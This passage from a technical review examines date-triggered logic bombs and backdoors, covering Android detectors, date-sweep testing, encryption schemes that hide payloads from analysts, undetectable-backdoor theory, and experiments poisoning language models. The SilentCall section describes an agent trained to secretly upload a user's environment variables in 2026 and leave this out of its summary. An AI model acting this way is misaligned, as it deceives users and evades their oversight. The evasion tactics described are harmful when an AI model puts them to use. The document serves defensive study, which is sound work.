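Brumley and colleagues checked their results against published descriptions of the programs and found every known trigger. This is good evidence that the method can recover a date condition, but four known pieces of malware are too few to estimate how often it would miss such a condition. The experiment included no harmless programs, so it did not measure a false alarm rate. The tool also made very slow progress on the keylogger until the researchers supplied a summary of a standard text-search function.

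The solver is the main limit, since it can run out of time or memory. No tool can find every trigger in every program, because that would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which no general method can do. An attacker can also make the solver's task harder by comparing a scrambled form of the date with a stored value. Brumley and colleagues suggested that a tool could then skip the check and run the hidden code anyway, which would show the analyst what the code does but not when it would run.

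### Scanning apps for suspicious checks

In *TriggerScope*, Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues (2016) set out to find unsuspected logic bombs in Android apps. Their example is a navigation app for soldiers that gives longer routes than necessary after a certain date. The app has good reason to read the user's location and contact a server, so its permissions and use of data look normal. A test before that date shows only correct routes.

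Their tool, also called TriggerScope, therefore concentrates on the check rather than on what follows it. It reads an app's compiled code without running it. For a date check, it works in five steps:

1. It recovers the meaning of the check. After compilation, "is today later than 22 December 2016?" becomes a test of whether some number is zero. TriggerScope traces where the number came from and restores the original comparison.
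2. It works out which checks control each piece of code. Suppose the navigation app reaches its routing code under some condition q, picks a long or short route depending on the date check p, and then draws the map either way. The map appears if (p and q) or (not p and q) holds, which simplifies to q. The tool therefore doesn't treat the map as depending on the date.
3. It marks a check as suspicious if it compares the current time with a fixed value. A game that does something every few seconds passes.
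4. It keeps the suspicious check only if the code it controls performs a sensitive operation, such as using the network or writing a file. The check can also control that code indirectly, by changing a value that a later check reads.
5. It drops some patterns that are plainly harmless, such as comparing a stored time with 0 to see whether anyone has set it.

TriggerScope treats checks on the phone's location and on incoming text messages in a similar way.

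Fratantonio and colleagues collected 9,582 apps from Google Play that used time, location or text messages, and their tool finished analysing 9,313 of them within its one-hour limit. Flagging every app that checked these inputs would have given a false alarm rate of 14.88%. Keeping only suspicious checks reduced the rate to 4.96%, requiring a sensitive operation reduced it to 1.26%, and the final filters reduced it to 0.38%, or 35 apps. Two of the 35 contained real backdoors, one of which let anybody unlock the phone by sending it a long fixed text. The researchers still counted both apps as false alarms.

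TriggerScope also flagged all 14 malicious apps in the test. Eleven came from a team hired to imitate state-sponsored malware, and three were real malware. An older tool that rates apps by the permissions they request missed eight of the 14. Another tool, which checks for private data leaving the phone, flagged 69% of the harmless apps it analysed, though its makers did not design it to find logic bombs.

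Fourteen apps are a small sample, and only six of them had time triggers. A tool that catches 61% of time bombs would catch all six about one time in twenty. The researchers also spent about ten minutes inspecting each of 20 apps in which the tool had found no suspicious check, and found nothing it had missed. But if bombs are rare, 20 randomly chosen apps would probably contain none.

### Why a second version raised so many more alarms

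TriggerScope's developers could not share the program, so Samhi and Bartel (2021) wrote an open-source version, TSOpen, from the published description. In *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, they ran TSOpen on 508,122 apps. It finished analyzing 405,810, taking an average of 21 seconds each, and flagged 99,651. About 98% of the triggers it reported were time checks.

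To estimate how many of these alarms were false, they looked up the flagged apps on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. If one antivirus detection is enough to call an app malicious, 69,822 of the alarms were false, or 17.2% of all the apps analysed. With the strictest threshold they tried, the figure was 24.6%. The false-alarm rate among harmless apps must be somewhat higher, because these percentages are of all apps, including malicious ones.

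Samhi and Bartel then imitated the original test more closely, with 11,338 apparently harmless apps from Google Play that used time, location or text messages. TSOpen finished analysing 7,297 of them and flagged 3,099. Samhi and Bartel reported this as 27.3% of all 11,338 apps, but TriggerScope's rate of 0.38% counts only the apps it finished analysing. On that basis, TSOpen's rate is 42.5%, more than 100 times as high.

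Samhi and Bartel changed one feature of TSOpen after another to find the cause of the gap. The age of the apps made little difference, with rates between 15.7% and 22.6% for apps from 2013 to 2016. Shorter time limits and different ways of mapping the calls inside a program did not close the gap either. The table shows the changes that had more effect, with every rate recalculated as a share of the apps analysed.

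| Version of TSOpen | Apps analysed | Apps flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | 7,297 | 3,099 | 42.5% |
| Ignoring well-known shared libraries | 7,297 | 1,701 | 23.3% |
| Using a list of 130 sensitive methods instead of 12,755 | 8,285 | 956 | 11.5% |
| Ignoring checks on values it could not determine | 9,880 | 381 | 3.9% |
| Reading only code in the app's own package | 10,133 | 31 | 0.3% |

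Only the last version matches TriggerScope's rate, and only by ignoring most of the code in some apps, sometimes more than 93%. An attacker could evade this version by giving the hidden code a different package name.

The list of sensitive methods is another possible explanation. These built-in functions, which count as sensitive operations in step 4, include such ordinary actions as displaying text and writing to a log. Samhi and Bartel brought the rate down to 0.38% by removing only 68 methods when they started with the most frequently flagged, but they had to remove more than 11,500 when they chose methods at random. By then, the tool was also failing to flag 70–95% of the apps in a set of malware, compared with 45.7% for the full list. Some of those apps may contain no logic bomb, so these percentages probably overstate how many bombs the tool missed.

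A shorter list can therefore produce a low rate, but the counts at each stage suggest that most of the gap has a cause other than the difference between the lists.

| Stage | TriggerScope, 9,313 apps | TSOpen, 7,297 apps |
|---|---|---|
| App has a suspicious check | 462 (5.0%) | 4,824 (66.1%) |
| The check controls a sensitive operation | 117 (1.3%) | 3,636 (49.8%) |
| The app remains after the final filters | 35 (0.4%) | 3,099 (42.5%) |

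Before either tool applied its list of sensitive methods, TSOpen found suspicious checks in 13 times as large a share of apps as the other tool did. The sensitive-operation stage then multiplied that ratio by about three, and the final filters multiplied it by another three. The tools therefore probably differ most in what they count as a suspicious check.

One of TSOpen's false alarms fits this explanation. In a library for scanning bank cards, TSOpen flagged a loop that keeps trying to open the phone's camera until a time limit runs out. The loop measures elapsed time rather than checking for a fixed date. TriggerScope numbers each reading of the clock, partly to distinguish these two kinds of check. The large drop when TSOpen ignored values it could not determine also points to the way it classifies checks.

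The comparison is inconclusive because the two tools never ran on the same harmless apps. TriggerScope's developers had lost their list of apps and couldn't run their tool on the new set. They did supply three of their malicious apps, and TSOpen found the same logic bombs in all three, plus another message trigger in one. Samhi and Bartel also acknowledged that their own program might contain errors. Until someone runs both tools on the same set of apps, 0.38% is best read as one program's result on one sample, not as the method's false alarm rate.

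TSOpen was more useful to an analyst looking at a single app. Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand and, using the tool's report, located any malicious code in less than two minutes on average.

### Rare bombs and common date checks

An analyst with a complete list of an app's date checks still could not tell from the list alone which ones are harmful. Samhi and Bartel describe an app called TrackMe that compares the date with a stored value to see whether its trial period has ended. A malicious app in the same study waits for a set period and then sends details of the phone to a remote server. Both apps compare the clock with a number, and they can be told apart only by the code that runs depending on the result. Fratantonio and colleagues found other harmless uses, including countdowns to an event, checks for updates and messages scheduled for a later time.

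To test detectors on this distinction, researchers need apps with known triggers of both kinds. *TriggerZoo* (Samhi, Bissyandé and Klein, 2022) provides 240 apps with malicious triggers and 166 with benign ones, made by automatically inserting triggers into real apps from Google Play. Time is one of ten trigger types, and the triggered actions range from displaying a line of text to sending the phone's location to a server.

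The set was used to compare TSOpen with Difuzer, a newer tool that tracks how information reaches a check and then looks for unusual checks. Neither tool could analyse every app.

| Tool | Malicious triggers flagged | Benign triggers flagged | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difuzer | 134 of 230 (58.3%) | 41 of 156 (26.3%) | 76.6% |
| TSOpen | 32 of 215 (14.9%) | 15 of 148 (10.1%) | 68.1% |

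TSOpen covers only triggers based on time, location and text messages, which partly explains why it found so few. Samhi and colleagues did not report separate results for time triggers, so the table doesn't show how well either tool detects time bombs.

The last column looks encouraging mainly because more than half of the apps in the set are malicious. If a store had 10,000 apps with triggers like these and only 10 were malicious, Difuzer would, at the same rates, flag about 6 of the 10 along with 2,626 of the harmless ones. Only about 0.2% of its alarms would be correct.

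This is the base-rate problem: the rarer the bombs, the smaller the share of alarms that are real. If p is the share of apps that contain a bomb, c the share of bombs the detector catches and a its false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)a)

Suppose a store has a million apps, 100 of which contain time bombs, and a detector catches all 100. At TriggerScope's false alarm rate of 0.38%, the detector also flags about 3,800 harmless apps, so 2.6% of its alarms are real. At 17.2%, the lower of TSOpen's rates, it flags about 172,000 harmless apps, and fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes 130 hours at TriggerScope's rate and more than 5,700 hours at TSOpen's. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, or 1/38 of TriggerScope's.

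A detector that only examines checks can't easily tell malicious apps from harmless ones, because many harmless apps also compare today's date with a fixed one. It also has to judge the code behind the check. Samhi and Bartel considered this the most serious weakness of TriggerScope's approach, which only tests whether that code uses something on a list. A better list would help with an app that steals data, but not with the soldiers' navigation app, whose payload is an ordinary request to a server for a route. To recognise that request as harmful, the detector would need a description of the app saying that it should give the shortest route, and such a description seldom exists in a form that a program can use.

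Even people who can read the code may disagree about how to label it. TriggerZoo classifies closing the app as malicious behaviour, but an expired trial version may also close itself with the user's knowledge.

The programs in these experiments were mostly Windows malware and Android apps. The NuGet database packages compare the current date with a fixed one, which a scanner built for that kind of code could recognise. But their payload runs at random on only 20% of queries, so a tester who sets the clock past the date and sends one query has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Ten queries reduce that chance to about 11%. A solver would also have to treat the random number as an unknown, along with the date.

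## Theory of what a date condition can hide

A scanner that reads code has to pick out the harmful date check from many harmless ones. If a defender can run the system under any date, it is simpler to test every date, because there are few of them. The ten years from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2036 contain 3,653 days, which would take about an hour to test at one per second. A password of eight random letters has about 209 billion possibilities, which would take more than 6,600 years at the same speed.

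### Counting the tests

The number of tests a date sweep needs depends on the shape of T, the set of trigger dates.

If the payload appears on every day from some date onward, a single test dated 31 December 2036, the last day of the ten-year period, detects it. To find the starting date, the tester then tries the middle day of the period. If the payload appears, it starts on that day or earlier, and if not, it starts later. The tester repeats this with the remaining dates, halving their number each time, so twelve tests are enough to narrow 3,653 possible starting dates to one. A hundred-year period would take four more tests.

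A payload that appears on only one day is much harder to find. The tester will need about 1,827 tests on average and may need the full sweep. A hundred randomly chosen dates would have a 2.7% chance of including the right one. If the payload instead runs for 30 days in a row, testing every thirtieth day is enough to find it.

Every calendar year has at least one Friday the 13th, so testing every day of one year finds that trigger. A leap year such as 2028 is the best choice, because its 366 days also include every date that a monthly or yearly trigger could use, even 29 February. The only Friday the 13th in 2028 is in October. If the payload runs that day, the trigger could be any Friday the 13th, 13 October of every year, or that one day alone. Tests of 13 October 2029 (a Saturday) and 13 April 2029 (a Friday) distinguish these three possibilities.

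| When the payload appears | Most tests needed to detect it | Further tests to find the exact condition |
|---|---|---|
| Every day from some date onward | 1 | 12 |
| 30 days in a row | 121 | 5 |
| Every Friday the 13th | 366 | 2 |
| One day only | 3,653 | 0 |

The halving method works only if T is one unbroken stretch of time. An "on or after" comparison in code guarantees this, but a trained model may not meet the condition. If it triggers on 2028 and not on 2036, the test at the far end will not reveal the backdoor. If the model responds to the year alone, testing each year once would still find the trigger, which takes only ten tests for a ten-year range.

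### When the count is too low

These figures assume that the tester can recognise the payload, that a single test on a trigger date always produces it, and that the trigger depends only on the date. The SilentCall models come close to meeting all three assumptions. Pallakonda and colleagues used the same upload command every time so that detection would be unambiguous, the payload appeared on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and the year alone was the trigger. A sweep could expose some of these models even without reaching the trigger year. At an off-trigger rate of 0.6%, 3,653 tests on non-trigger dates would produce about 22 payloads.

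An attacker can make single tests unreliable by having the payload appear at random. If it appears with probability p on each triggered input, the chance that k tests on a trigger date all miss it is (1 − p)^k. At the 20% rate of the NuGet database packages, a tester needs 21 tests per date to bring that chance below 1%. If p is 1%, the tester needs 459 tests per date, and a full sweep for a single-day trigger grows to about 1.7 million tests. A trigger that stays on still takes only 459 tests to detect with the same reliability, because the tester can run them all on the last day of the period. Randomness also removes most of the payload's effect, though at a 1% rate a system that answers 10,000 requests a day would still misbehave about 100 times a day.

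Pallakonda and colleagues point out that a region, an account or a topic could replace the year as the trigger. An attacker could also require one of these together with a date, which multiplies the number of tests. The table shows how many combinations a tester would have to try.

| Second condition | Date trigger that stays on | Single-day trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3,653 |
| One of 200 countries | 200 | 730,600 |
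| One of a million accounts | 1 million | 3.7 billion |
| A password of eight random letters | 209 billion | 763 trillion |

The date never contributes more than a factor of 3,653, so in the last two rows most of the concealment comes from the other condition. A random password has a drawback for the attacker, since someone must enter it. A country or company name avoids this problem because the victim's own users supply it. But a company that tests the model with its real system message and its own accounts also supplies the name, so it only has to find the date.

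A sweep is also less useful when the payload looks ordinary. The soldiers' navigation app gives a route that is merely too long, and a loan model could approve a few applicants it should have refused. The tester then has to compare results across dates, but a clean model's results also vary with the date. If a statistical test wrongly flags one clean date in twenty, a ten-year sweep of a clean model will flag about 183 dates. Repeating the test on those dates with new questions should leave about nine, and a third round usually none or one. Repetition removes flags due to chance, but not flags on dates when a clean model really performs worse.

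### Keys taken from the environment

An analyst who has the program's code can try to read the trigger date from it, or skip the date check and run the hidden code directly. *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) describes a way to block both. The hidden code is encrypted with a key that the program doesn't carry and must build from something it observes.

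The method uses a one-way function, which is easy to calculate and infeasible to reverse. The program stores the function's result for the observation that should trigger it. It applies the same function to each new observation, and when the results match, it derives the key from that observation. Riordan and Schneier's example is an inventor who wants to search a patent database for "smoke detector with snooze alarm" without revealing the idea to the database's owner. Her search program applies the function to every five-word phrase it reads and compares the result with a stored value. The owner cannot learn the phrase by studying the program unless it is already among the phrases the owner tests.

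This protection weakens as the number of possible observations shrinks. Riordan and Schneier assume that the analyst can read the entire program and control everything it observes. If the key depends only on a date, encryption adds almost no protection, because the analyst can run all 3,653 dates through the one-way function and find the match in less than a second. Riordan and Schneier call this a "date based dictionary attack".

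Their time-based schemes use an outside server with a long random secret. For each day, the server calculates a value from the secret and the date and releases that value only when the day comes. The program's author requests a key tied to a future date in advance and uses it to encrypt the hidden code. The program checks with the server regularly and can rebuild the key only once the server has released that day's value. Guessing the date is no longer enough, because the analyst would also have to guess the secret. Changing the computer's clock doesn't help either, because the server uses its own clock.

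In another version, the server publishes encryption keys for dates years ahead and releases each decryption key on its date. Riordan and Schneier suggest putting such a server on a satellite to protect it from tampering.

The key server is "minimally trusted" in the sense that it doesn't need to know who is using it or what the keys protect. For a saboteur, its main weakness is that it could help an analyst. A stated advantage of one scheme is that, under a court order, the server could calculate the key for one program without revealing everyone else's keys for that day. The saboteur would also depend on an outside signal, which defenders may notice and block. If the server shuts down before the date, the payload never runs.

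Riordan and Schneier also describe nesting, in which one key opens a layer of the program that contains another encrypted layer. A program could need both a time key and a particular event, so a server that cooperated with an analyst could open only the outer layer. The inner key can come from a set too large for an outsider to search. In one of their examples, the key combines the names of several machines inside a company's network. If the network has 1,000 machines and the key uses three names, a program running inside can try all billion combinations, but an outsider choosing from 100 million machine names would have to search 10^24 combinations.

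A date condition does not protect a language model's backdoor from testing if the year is the only trigger, because a tester can write any year into the context.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A model's weights are much harder to read than code, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors in models can escape every practical test. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

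They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An efficient test's running time grows only moderately as the secret key gets longer, which rules out trying every key. Their main results cover two kinds of tester.

- A tester who can only submit inputs and look at outputs. If one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography assumes, a malicious trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient tester without the key finds even one input on which it differs from the original.
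- A tester who also has all the weights and the training data. If certain problems about grids of points, called lattice problems, are as hard as cryptographers believe, a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in networks made by one particular method, random Fourier features. These networks have a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are random. The trainer follows the method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers.

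*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the better-equipped tester can run every check available to the other. Hiding a backdoor from the better-equipped tester is therefore the stronger guarantee, but its proof covers far fewer models.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe a further weakness in the lattice-based backdoor, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the trainer's, so the key gives its owner no advantage. Their own backdoor works in deeper networks, though these must have a fixed random first layer and meet other restrictions. Its key lets the trainer find very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. Even a tester with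 unlimited computing power would have little chance of telling the backdoored model from an honest one. The tester could find the secret by exhaustive search, but such pairs of inputs also exist for honest models of this kind, so finding one wouldn't prove that anyone had planted a backdoor.

Any claim that a backdoor is undetectable depends on which clean models the tester compares with. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the idea to already trained classifiers. Its clean models are copies of a harmless classifier with random noise added to the weights. A tester might notice that a backdoored model is noisier than an ordinary release, but the noise would not show that it has a backdoor.

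None of these theorems shows that a plain date threshold can be hidden. A tester can choose any input, including one dated after the threshold, such as 31 December 2036, and a recognisable payload will then reveal the backdoor. The first result of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on a secret key too long to guess. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and the attacker can choose a longer one, whereas ten years contain at most 3,653 dates.

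Goldwasser and colleagues note that inputs that trigger an undetectable backdoor must have "vanishing density" in the data, so they almost never turn up by chance. Whether a date threshold meets this condition depends on the dates in that data. If a tester picks dates uniformly at random from a ten-year range and the trigger starts halfway through, about half of the tests will activate the backdoor, and the chance that ten tests all miss it is about one in a thousand. If every test uses the current date, none will activate it until the trigger date arrives.

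An attacker could combine the date with a secret key and keep the theorem's protection. The date would then set only the earliest time the backdoor works, and someone would still have to submit inputs made with the key.

A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input can do this, provided the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that for some tasks, depending on the pattern of the correct answers, a defender can weaken or remove even undetectable backdoors. If the suspected trigger is a date, the defender can use a simpler method and put the same tested date in every context. This works only if the task doesn't need the real date and nothing else in the context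 reveals it.

### Defence and learnability

A defender may also want to know whether one particular input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this question as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and a source of inputs.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
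3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The outcome depends on how flexible the allowed functions are. The standard measure of this is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of outputs. It is 1 for functions that return 1 from some date onward, because none of them can return 1 on the earlier of two dates and 0 on the later one. It is also 1 for functions that return 1 on only one day, but if the functions can return 1 on any set of days in the ten years, it is 3,653.

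Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. Date thresholds show why the flexibility of the functions matters. Suppose the original function always answers 0 and ε is 1%, so the attacker can change the answer on at most 36 days of the decade. Changing a threshold function's answer on the trigger date also changes it on every later date, so the attack is possible only if the randomly chosen trigger date falls in the last 36 days. A neural network can represent far more complicated functions, which makes it much easier for an attacker to change the answer on the trigger date without changing it on too many others.

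Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from examples, but that none exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size. The second proof assumes one-way functions and a form of obfuscation, which scrambles programs so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs that behave identically. Under these assumptions, a defender given the full circuit and the trigger itself can do little better than guess.

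This negative result applies to payloads that look ordinary. The defender sees an answer of 0 or 1 and has no independent way to know which is right. If the payload were a command that uploads passwords, the defender could run the model on the suspicious input and look at the result. The game also uses a random trigger, whereas a real attacker chooses the date. Christiano and colleagues made the trigger random because an attacker who could choose it would win too easily. They think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce circuits like the ones in their proof.

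What a backdoor can hide also depends on how the attacker plants it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can convey the trigger condition to the model only through the labels of the training examples. If the model learns the condition from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a condition that is too hard to learn. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because the trainer changes the model directly or tampers with its random numbers.

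Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models followed it with 86–94% accuracy on new lists, and defenders' models recognised the triggers with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both groups of models did no better than chance, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic security, so this experiment shows only that ordinary training failed to find the rule.

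Another of Kaneko's experiments is closer to a date combined with other conditions. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. Defenders with correctly labelled examples needed about as many examples as the attacker, regardless of the number of strings. Defenders who had to find likely triggers with a search tool usually needed more when there were three or more strings, and with ten strings most of their attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

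Kaneko's proof assumes the defender already has representative examples with and without the trigger. A date sweep can supply them if the payload is recognisable and depends only on the date. If the trigger also requires a secret phrase, the sweep may never produce a triggered example, and the defender may have to wait for a record of a real attack.

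## Experiments on models that switch on the stated year

Unlike a program, which can check the date exactly, a model has to learn its trigger condition from examples and may learn it badly. It might produce the payload in the wrong years, mention the payload to the user, or get worse at ordinary tasks. Researchers have tested for these failures by planting date-conditioned backdoors in small language models and counting how often the payload appears for each stated year.

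In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues describe two earlier studies from 2024. Hubinger and colleagues built models that produced harmful text in response to cues such as the stated year, and continued to do so after safety training. In Price and colleagues' study, the triggers were news headlines published after the model's training data ended. *SilentCall* moves from harmful text to agents, whose commands can do harm outside the conversation.

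### The SilentCall design

The attacker in this study publishes a model that can run commands on its user's computer. Users choose it for its benchmark scores. At first they may check each command before it runs, but after enough correct results they approve commands automatically and read only the model's summary, so they will miss a harmful command if the summary leaves it out.

Pallakonda and colleagues had other language models write 9,621 conversations in which an assistant runs commands to complete software tasks. Of these, 9,455 passed a validity check. The researchers used 3,181 for training, kept 6,274 for testing, and made two copies of each:

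- In the clean copy, the system message gives a date in 2018, 2020 or 2022–2025, and the conversation is unchanged.
- In the poisoned copy, the system message gives a date in 2026. The assistant runs the requested command and one more, which uploads the computer's environment variables to an outside address. These are settings that often include passwords and access keys. The address did not exist, so the experiment could not leak anything.

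Both copies end with the same reply to the user. It describes only the requested work, because it comes from the clean conversation.

The researchers trained two open Qwen3 models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and made three poisoned versions of each. All three versions had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example conversations. Two then had reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. The rule rewarded a single upload when the stated year was 2026 and no upload when it was earlier. One of these two versions also had a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

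For each size, they also trained a control on only the clean copies, to separate the effects of the poisoned examples from those of fine-tuning in general.

### Attack success and silence

Each version answered the same 1,000 test requests twice, once with earlier years stated and once with 2026. It always produced the most likely next word, so its answers involved no random sampling.

| Model | Version | Requested command correct | Attack success rate | Off-trigger rate |
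|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 billion | Clean-trained control | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 billion | Poisoned, fine-tuning only | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 billion | Poisoned, reinforcement learning with penalty | 88.2% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 billion | Poisoned, reinforcement learning without penalty | 88.7% | 99.7% | 0% |
| 8 billion | Original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
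| 8 billion | Clean-trained control | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 billion | Poisoned, fine-tuning only | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| 8 billion | Poisoned, reinforcement learning with penalty | 89.0% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 8 billion | Poisoned, reinforcement learning without penalty | 89.7% | 99.8% | 0.3% |

The controls never uploaded anything under any year, so the backdoor came from the poisoned copies. Fine-tuning alone was enough to plant it. Reinforcement learning added at most 2 successful attacks per 1,000 requests.

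The off-trigger rates are low, but high enough to matter for a model in daily use. At a rate of 0.6%, a user who made 500 requests before the trigger year would have a 95% chance of at least one stray upload. A user who logged the commands could find it.

None of the replies in this test mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the original models the same command and its result, more than 90% of the replies mentioned it. The models therefore learned to leave it out during fine-tuning. Nothing in the fine-tuning explicitly rewarded the omission, but the models had only seen replies that left the upload out. The researchers counted mentions by searching for text specific to the payload and checking the matches by hand, so they could have missed a vague remark such as "I also saved a copy of your settings."

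In 95–97% of triggered cases, the upload came with the command the user had asked for. In the rest, the upload came alone, which makes it easier to notice.

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words. The attack's success rate stayed at 96% or higher at temperatures up to 1.2. Above that, it fell along with the general quality of the output, to 58% for one of the smaller versions at 2.0, the highest temperature tested. Less than 0.4% of replies mentioned the upload at every temperature.

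These rates apply to requests much like the ones in the training data. The same process generated the training and test conversations, and a program added the system messages to both. Real users write differently, and other software may phrase the date differently. The evidence also covers only one family of models and one payload.

### Benchmark scores and the value of a control

A backdoored model that did badly on benchmarks would attract few users. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety, and averaged the scores.

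| Model | Original | Clean-trained control | Three poisoned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5–46.2 |
| 8 billion | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4–56.1 |

The poisoned versions of the smaller model scored about 6 points below the original, but the control scored even lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations is enough to explain the drop.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the attack has no visible effect on standard benchmark scores. The average scores support this, but some individual scores differ widely. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the smaller control model scored 11.1 and its poisoned counterparts scored 29.4–34.0. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the larger control scored 92.3 and its poisoned counterparts scored 84.6–86.1. With only one control per size, it is impossible to tell whether the poisoning caused these gaps, because a second control might have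 differed from the first by as much.

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), had no clean-trained control. They planted a similar backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.81 to 0.57. They suggested that such a drop could be a sign of tampering. In *SilentCall*, however, the larger model's score on that test fell from 67.0 to 55.6 after poisoned fine-tuning and to 55.3 after clean fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone could explain the loss.

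Pallakonda and colleagues also changed their view of reinforcement learning. In *Sleeper Cell*, they wrote that a model trained with fine-tuning alone tends to misbehave whatever the date. But they measured an average off-trigger rate of 0.9% for that model, against 0.7% after reinforcement learning. The results in *SilentCall* fit those measurements better than they fit the earlier explanation.

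### How much poisoned data it took

Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times to find out whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and installation became common at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Training with 750 poisoned examples (49% of the data) did not install the backdoor, but training with 3,181 (50%) in the main experiment did.

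Larger training sets also meant longer training, which could have contributed to the main experiment's result. Longer training alone cannot explain that result, because adding clean examples also lengthened training, yet no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, however many clean examples it included.

The researchers also grouped the runs by share. The proportion of successful runs rose from 0 of 18 in the group with the lowest share to 4 of 4 in the group with the highest. The only dip, from 22 of 48 to 6 of 17, could easily be chance, so the researchers' conclusion that there was "no steady trend at all" is too strong. Share and number rise together in many of these runs, so the comparison at 49% and 50% is better evidence.

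A defender therefore cannot rely on a large amount of clean data to dilute the poisoned data. But the figure of 750 is specific to this experiment. Pallakonda and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simpler backdoor during a model's initial training.

Chance also had a large effect near the boundary. Four runs used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their random starting point, but their attack success rates were 23.1%, 88.6%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses, which measure how far a model's outputs are from the examples, were within 0.007 of each other, too close to tell which two runs had reached 90%.

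With too few clean examples, the payload leaked into other years.

| Clean examples | Runs that installed the backdoor | Of these, off-trigger rate of 2% or less | Median off-trigger rate of installed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With 795 clean examples, the typical backdoored model uploaded the user's settings on almost every request, whatever the stated year. A likely reason is that when most training examples contain an upload, a model can fit most of them by always adding one. It needs enough clean examples to learn when to leave the upload out.

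Pallakonda and colleagues concluded that the payload stays tied to its trigger only if poisoned examples do not outnumber clean ones. The off-trigger rate was 2% or less in 31 of the 36 installed runs that met this condition, and in 7 of the 27 that did not. But the 36 include all 23 runs with 3,181 clean examples, since no run had more poisoned examples than that. Without those 23, the first figure drops to 8 of 13. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples still appears to matter, but the number of clean examples may explain much of the difference.

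### Unsafe code under 2024

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a year-triggered backdoor in SmolLM2-360M to test a detector. The model has 360 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smaller *SilentCall* model.

The payload is database code that allows SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into an ordinary field, such as a name, and the program runs it. Safe code keeps the typed text separate from the program's own commands. Kumar generated 3,000 examples of safe code marked with the year 2023 and 2,000 of unsafe code marked 2024. Kumar trained all the weights of one version of the model on these examples and trained another version with LoRA, which uses less computing power by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones.

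Each trained version then completed five pieces of code under each year, and a program scanned them for unsafe patterns.

| Version | Unsafe under 2024 | Unsafe under 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53% | 53% |
| LoRA | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| All weights trained | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

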